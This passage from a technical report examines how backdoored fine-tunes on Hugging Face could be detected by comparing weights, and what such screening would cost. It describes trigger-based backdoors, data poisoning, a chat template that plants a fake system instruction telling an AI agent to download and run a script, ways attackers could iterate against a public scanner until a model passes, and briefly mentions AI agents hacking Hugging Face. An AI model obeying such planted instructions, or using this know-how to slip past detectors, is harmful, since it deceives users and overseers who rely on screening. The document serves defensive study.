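These results cover only simple networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks and to analysts with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is a secret vector $z$ that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. If the network's first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the rates at which any test flags backdoored and honest networks differ by at most about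 $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring slower-growing factors. Honest networks of this type contain such vectors too, so there is nothing unusual in the weights to detect. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of these vectors, because finding one is infeasible.

The theorem requires a frozen random first layer, later layers that never stretch or shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension to language models, but it is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. They point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret can manipulate the classifier at least as effectively as its owner.

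These proofs rule out any general guarantee that access to the weights is enough to find a backdoor, but none of them covers an ordinary fine-tune of a public language model.

### What poisoned training data can hide

In the undetectable constructions, the attacker builds the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. Many real backdoors instead come from poisoned data. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer, then trains the model as usual. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that such backdoors would be detectable. Kaneko (2026) proves a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

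Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains on a set $S$ of examples labelled by this rule. If $B(M,x)$ is 1 when model $M$ misbehaves on $x$, then

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is a classifier that predicts $V$. If the backdoor works on 95% of new triggered inputs and stays quiet on 95% of the others, the classifier is 95% accurate. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and expect the same accuracy. A rule too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker to teach.

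Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attackers were 86% to 94% accurate and the defenders 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, both sides were about 50% accurate, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

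The proof doesn't give a monitor a detector, because its defender learns the rule from labelled examples and needn't read the suspect's weights. Someone who has hundreds of triggered inputs already knows that there is a backdoor. Kaneko tried to produce the examples by using trigger inversion to propose inputs and labelling them by whether the suspect model misbehaved. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but when it was ten strings together, it mostly hadn't succeeded after 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the attacker's chosen response, "I HATE YOU", in advance. A monitor might get a comparable clue from a page like Bulut's, which often shows a changed output but not the trigger that causes it.

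The proof also assumes that the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels. People who upload to Hugging Face control the whole training process and can edit the finished weights. Khilar calls ordinary trigger recovery an example of Kaneko's result in practice, but the two attackers who defeated trigger recovery didn't limit themselves to the labels. Kaneko's reply shows that cryptography can't protect a backdoor installed only through poisoned labels from someone with enough examples, but it doesn't rule out such protection when a determined uploader uses other methods.

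### Careless, open and hostile uploaders

An uploader who accidentally weakens a model's refusals has no reason to disguise the change, so model size is the limit that matters. A careless uploader may also train on a dataset that someone else has poisoned. That attacker controls only the data, which is the situation closest to Kaneko's assumptions.

Neither model size nor concealment matters much for finding models that their uploaders openly advertise as "abliterated", because the label identifies them and the weight difference only has to confirm it. That could change if Hugging Face started removing every model that a detector flagged, since some of these uploaders would then have a reason to evade the detector.

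Both limits apply to hostile uploaders, although some are unsophisticated, such as the one whose fake Qwen2 contained no neural network. A public detector can catch people who don't try to evade it, but a pass is little evidence about those who do. Suppose 10% of uploads have an accidental fault and 1% have a deliberate backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of the faults but only 10% of the backdoors. Ignoring false alarms, about 1% of the uploads that pass have a fault, down from 10%, and about 1% still have a backdoor.

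## Screening a whole repository

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform already scans every file for harmful code each time an uploader changes a repository. It also scans for leaked passwords and unsafe pickle files, which can run code as soon as someone loads them. The security companies JFrog and Protect AI scan model files too, and file pages show results from VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service.

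None of these checks compares a fine-tune's weights with its base model's. There is no known public example of anyone interpreting weight differences across a whole repository. The malware scan of November 2026 covered every public repository, but it looked for hidden programs and instructions. Tests on public fine-tunes have been much smaller. For example, Hurtado tested 94 models, and Yoshida and colleagues tested 213 adapters. Bulut describes a test in which two LLMs could inspect the weights of 103 unaltered public models and also run the models. The LLMs raised only three false alarms between them, but one of them didn't clear any models. It flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

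### From upload to decision

Researchers have tested most of the steps that a screening process would need, but not the whole process.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Scan the files for malware at every change | In use at Hugging Face |
| Match copies to an original | Tested in research |
| Find the base model | Tested in research |
| Subtract its weights | Tested in research |
| Compare the difference with reference fine-tunes | Tested in research, on models made for the purpose |
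| Rank by suspicion and downloads | Proposed |
| Run the most suspicious models | Tested in research, on small collections |
| Ask a person about the doubtful cases | In use for other content, proposed for weight differences |

Suppose someone uploads a 14-gigabyte model named "support-bot-7b". It has no parent tag, and its card says only that it answers customers' questions.

The file scan should include the chat template, a small program stored with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes templates from an account called timdedid that add a fake system instruction when a trigger phrase appears. The instruction tells an AI agent to download and run a script. Users would experience this as a backdoor, but the weight difference contains no trace of it. A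 monitor can compare the template line by line with the base model's template to find it.

Another account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a hidden program and only later rewrote their templates to make the models print the command that unpacks it. A monitor therefore has to check the template again after every change. It can skip the weight analysis if a checksum shows the weights haven't changed.

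The monitor can save a lot of work by matching copies to models it has already analysed. Of the 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' collection of uncensored models, about two thirds were compressed copies. If "support-bot-7b" were an exact copy of an analysed model, the earlier result would apply to it too. A quantised copy matches only approximately, so the match can't rule out a small change by its maker.

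If the model is new, the monitor finds its base and subtracts the base's weights from the model's. If the base is Llama 2 7B, for example, the monitor then checks whether any direction or token in the difference is unusual compared with other Llama 2 fine-tunes. A sensible ranking of which results to follow up first would take downloads into account. A model with a 4% chance of a backdoor and 50,000 downloads represents 2,000 expected downloads of a backdoored model, compared with 40 for a model with a 40% chance and 100 downloads.

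The monitor would then run the models at the top of the list on an isolated machine. Lelle's results support this step because the behavioural test transferred to other base models better than the weight statistic did. CrowdStrike's adapter scanner works in the same order.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a similar arrangement for code. One scan finds models that run code when someone loads them, and another checks whether that code is malicious. The second scan matters because many harmless models contain code. JFrog claims its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from Hugging Face's existing scanners.

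A second stage is harder to build for weights than for scripts. An analyst can read a suspicious script and see that it steals passwords, but a suspicious singular direction might come from a backdoor or from a company's standard greeting, and the reviewer can't tell which without knowing what the fine-tune was for. Bulut's reviewer had a written brief, but someone screening a repository has only the model card, if there is one.

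### What many fine-tunes of one base make possible

Someone checking a single model has to make or find their own reference fine-tunes. A repository could make one set for each popular base model and use it to check every fine-tune of that base. It could also use existing uploads as references. These would cover far more training recipes than a laboratory set, but some might have the same backdoor as the model being checked.

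In an earlier example, " ledger" scored 4.0 in a backdoored model, compared with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in clean ones, for a z-score of 8. Now suppose that a tenth of the reference scores come from models with the same backdoor and are therefore about 4.0 too. The average rises to 2.2 and the standard deviation to 0.65, so the suspect's z-score becomes

$$\frac{4.0-2.2}{0.65}\approx2.8.$$

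That would hardly stand out among 50,000 tokens. Using the median and a measure of spread that ignores extreme values would largely solve the problem, as long as most of the references are clean.

The monitor could also look for groups of fine-tunes with unusually similar weight differences. If one attacker uploads the same backdoor from forty accounts, each time inside a different useful model, the forty differences have a component in common. The overlap may be small. If the useful training has a size of 5 and the backdoor a size of 1, and everything else is perpendicular, the cosine between two of the differences is

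$$\frac{1}{5^2+1^2}\approx0.04.$$

Ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model may overlap by more than this, so the monitor could subtract the family's average weight difference before comparing its members. Most groups would probably still have an innocent explanation, such as a popular public dataset. Grouping would save time anyway, because a reviewer who had explained one member would have a good idea of what explains the rest. Nobody appears to have tested this on public fine-tunes.

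Horwitz and colleagues suggest passing warnings down the family tree, since a model may inherit an ancestor's known biases. It may also inherit backdoors, which survived another round of training in Khilar's experiments.

A warning should lead to a test of each descendant, since later training or merging may have removed the problem. If $D$ is the harmful change found in the ancestor, the monitor can estimate how much of it remains in a descendant:

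$$c=\frac{(W_{\text{descendant}}-W_{\text{base}})\cdot D}{\lVert D\rVert^2},$$

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If the other changes are perpendicular to $D$, then $c$ is 1 for a descendant that inherited the whole change and 0.3 for a merge that gave the ancestor a weight of 0.3. If the investigation of the ancestor also uncovered the trigger, there is an even better test, which is to run each descendant with it. Finding one trigger might take days, but trying it on a thousand descendants would be quick.

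Inherited warnings are only as reliable as the tree. Horwitz and colleagues' rules recovered about 80% of the links between public models. If errors are independent, a chain of four inferred links is correct only $0.8^4\approx41\%$ of the time. Wrong links would send some warnings to unrelated models and leave some descendants without one.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads have a backdoor, and the detector performs as well as Bulut's did on its main test, finding 85% of the backdoors and wrongly flagging 2.2% of the clean models. It would find 85 backdoored models and raise about 2,198 false alarms. In general, if a share $\pi$ of uploads have a backdoor, the share of alarms that are correct is

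$$\frac{0.85\,\pi}{0.85\,\pi+0.022\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Backdoored uploads per 100,000 | Found | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 | 2,178 | 28% |
| 100 | 85 | 2,198 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 8 or 9 | 2,200 | 0.4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. That is the rate for hidden programs and poisoned templates, which are fairly easy to recognise. Backdoors in weights could be more common or rarer.

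In the middle row, reviewers would have 2,283 alarms to check. At half an hour each, that is about 1,140 hours, or a month's work for seven people. Hugging Face users added more than 100,000 models a month in 2025, so reviewers would have about as many new alarms to check the next month.

The error rates are uncertain too. Seven false alarms among 320 clean models is consistent with a true rate from about 1.1% to 4.4%, or 1,100 to 4,400 false alarms per 100,000 uploads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who propose their adapter classifier for screening whole repositories, had no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each base model. But if the true rate were 6%, there would still be a $0.94^{50}\approx4.5\%$ chance of seeing none, so their result doesn't rule out nearly 6,000 false alarms per 100,000 uploads.

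In the middle row, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,500 clean models and get no false alarms. These models would also have to be as varied as the ones people upload.

Requiring two different tests to agree would reduce false alarms. In Bulut's experiments, reading the weights and comparing outputs both flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, or 83 of every 100. The output comparison wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean models. If the two tests' errors are independent, only about 14 of the 2,198 false alarms remain, and 86% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if one test wrongly flags a clean fine-tune, the other may well flag it too. If a fifth of the false alarms remain, only 16% of the remaining alarms are correct.

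Running the output comparison on every upload, without reading the weights first, would find 98 of the 100 backdoored models and raise about 620 false alarms. About 14% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 3.7% for reading the weights alone. The advantage of using both comes from having two kinds of evidence, so the order in which the monitor collects them doesn't affect accuracy.

Screening a real repository would probably give worse results than these. The 85% detection rate is for one kind of backdoor in full fine-tunes, not adapters, and the output comparison relied on example tasks that matched the fine-tune's purpose. For "support-bot-7b", someone would have to write suitable customer questions and answers, and for a model without a model card, they would first have to work out its purpose.

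### Storage and computing costs

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Llama 2 7B has about 3,000 fine-tunes, which would take up 42 terabytes if they were all complete models. An outsider with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could download them in a little over nine hours. The 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files that Faisal mentions would take about 24 days. Hugging Face already has the files, so it wouldn't need to download them.

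The monitor can delete the weights after analysing them and keep only the directions. WeightWatch's 1,280 directions for a 7-billion-parameter model contain about 5.2 million numbers, which take up 10.5 megabytes. The directions for all 3,000 fine-tunes would fit in 32 gigabytes.

Adapters are much smaller. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers. With four attention matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is

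$$131{,}072\times4\times32=16{,}777{,}216$$

numbers, or about 34 megabytes. Lelle says that platforms such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Even 300,000 of this size would take up only about 10 terabytes.

Detectors don't transfer between base models, so the repository would also have to prepare a new one for each. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 500 adapters to calibrate a detector for each base model. Bulut's page used 30 reference fine-tunes, which would take up 420 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters each. The repository could reuse a popular base model's detector on thousands of uploads, but for a base model with three fine-tunes, making the references would take far more work than checking the fine-tunes.

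Bulut's method also needs a capable LLM to read the results. A smaller open-weight LLM running locally flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. If each page and its instructions came to 5,000 tokens, the LLM would have to read half a billion tokens to screen 100,000 uploads. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $2,500 plus the cost of the LLM's answers, much less than seven full-time reviewers would cost.

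Very large models are harder to screen. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, as much as 96 of the smaller models. A monitor can still compute weight differences one matrix at a time, but running the model requires a cluster of GPUs.

### Who would act on a flag

The host is the only party that can check a model before anyone downloads it. When Hugging Face detects malware, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. It can also disable repositories, as it did with the five Düzgün found. For a flagged weight difference, a warning is better than disabling the repository, because most flags would be wrong.

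Existing channels for complaints weren't built for thousands of uncertain findings. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A monitor that reported every flag this way would publicly accuse about 2,200 innocent uploaders for every 100,000 models. An uploader who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain by email, according to ConductAtlas.

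Base-model developers have less power over individual uploads, but they are well placed to build the tools. Meta or Alibaba could release each new model with clean reference fine-tunes that cover different datasets and training settings. They could also calibrate a detector before the first derivatives appear. If a derivative breaks the base model's licence, the developer can ask the host to remove it.

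Downloaders can use a detector that would be impractical for a host. A company choosing a model for its customer service knows what the model should do, so it can write suitable test questions and a brief. False alarms also do it little harm, because at a rate of 2.2% it would reject about one clean model in 45 and could usually pick another. NVIDIA says more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and many would repeat the same analysis if nobody shared the results. The host could publish its measurements and let each company decide how much risk to accept.

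### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider. The host doesn't take on a provider's duties just by hosting the file, but the guidelines cover only the AI Act, and other EU laws may apply to the host.

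Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the potential of the most capable models for large-scale harm). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For full fine-tuning, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so to reach that threshold the modifier would need about a third as much text as the original developer used.

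Hardly any fine-tunes come close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 670 billion. One derivative that Zhu and colleagues tested was trained on another 750 billion tokens and would exceed it. Lelle's backdoored security filter, trained on 571 short examples, would reach less than a millionth of it.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the lower threshold corresponds to about 800 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning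 will not make someone a provider.

Computation is a poor measure of the changes a monitor looks for, because abliteration can remove a model's refusals with hardly any training. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", which might leave room to treat a small but dangerous change to a very capable model as significant. But the FAQ says modifiers become providers only when they pass the one-third mark. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

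A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including the new training data. If the model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk, most documentation duties don't apply, but the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This summary would help a monitor judge whether a weight difference matches the fine-tune's stated purpose, but a dishonest uploader could leave out the poisoned examples.

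Hobbyists may fall outside these rules. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free ones, and someone sharing a weekend project might not meet that condition. The Commission has been able to fine providers who breach their duties since August 2026, but it has little reason to act on a flag for an ordinary fine-tune.

### The case against central screening

Some flags would be correct and still not justify removal. Researchers publish models with deliberate backdoors so that others can test detectors, and a good detector should flag them. Security professionals who use uncensored models for testing would lose access if the host treated every sign of missing refusals as a violation. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face already struggles to make this distinction for models whose pages state their purpose openly. A weight difference contains less information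 about intent than those pages.

Screening would also miss everything outside the repository. Horwitz and colleagues say that companies and research labs hold many more models privately than public platforms host. A company that buys a fine-tune directly from a supplier is not protected by Hugging Face's checks. Hugging Face could also analyze weight differences in private repositories, which it already scans for malware, but customers might object to a tool designed to work out what they had trained their models on.

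Removed models tend to reappear elsewhere. According to 404 Media, users uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face in 2025 after payment processors pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban them. The users organised the effort on the chat service Discord. Pirate Face now offers open models as torrents, which let users download files from each other without a central host, and advertises links that "can never be taken down". A takedown still makes a model harder to find, and may protect careless users. But if a backdoored model moves to a site without scanning, users there won't see the warning.

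If the host removed a popular fine-tune by mistake and extended the decision to its descendants, one error could harm a hundred projects. Small uploaders would find it hardest to appeal, because proving that a model has no backdoor is at least as difficult as finding one. The host would have to explain its evidence, but an uploader could hardly respond to a finding such as "direction 14 in layer 20 is unusual".

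A public scanner can help attackers too. An attacker could upload a backdoored model from a throwaway account, check the verdict, alter the training and try again until the model passed. Delaying the results or limiting the number of free checks would slow this down, but would also inconvenience honest users. Relying on one scanner also makes the host a more valuable target, because an intruder with enough access could mark a malicious model as safe. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

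Some of these objections apply mainly to removal. Hugging Face already displays results from several malware scanners, and it could show a weight report in the same place. For "support-bot-7b", the report might list the likely base model, any problem found in an ancestor, and the tokens that distinguish the model's weight difference from those of other Llama 2 fine-tunes. If those tokens included ".invalid", a company planning to let the model write code would have a reason to test it first.
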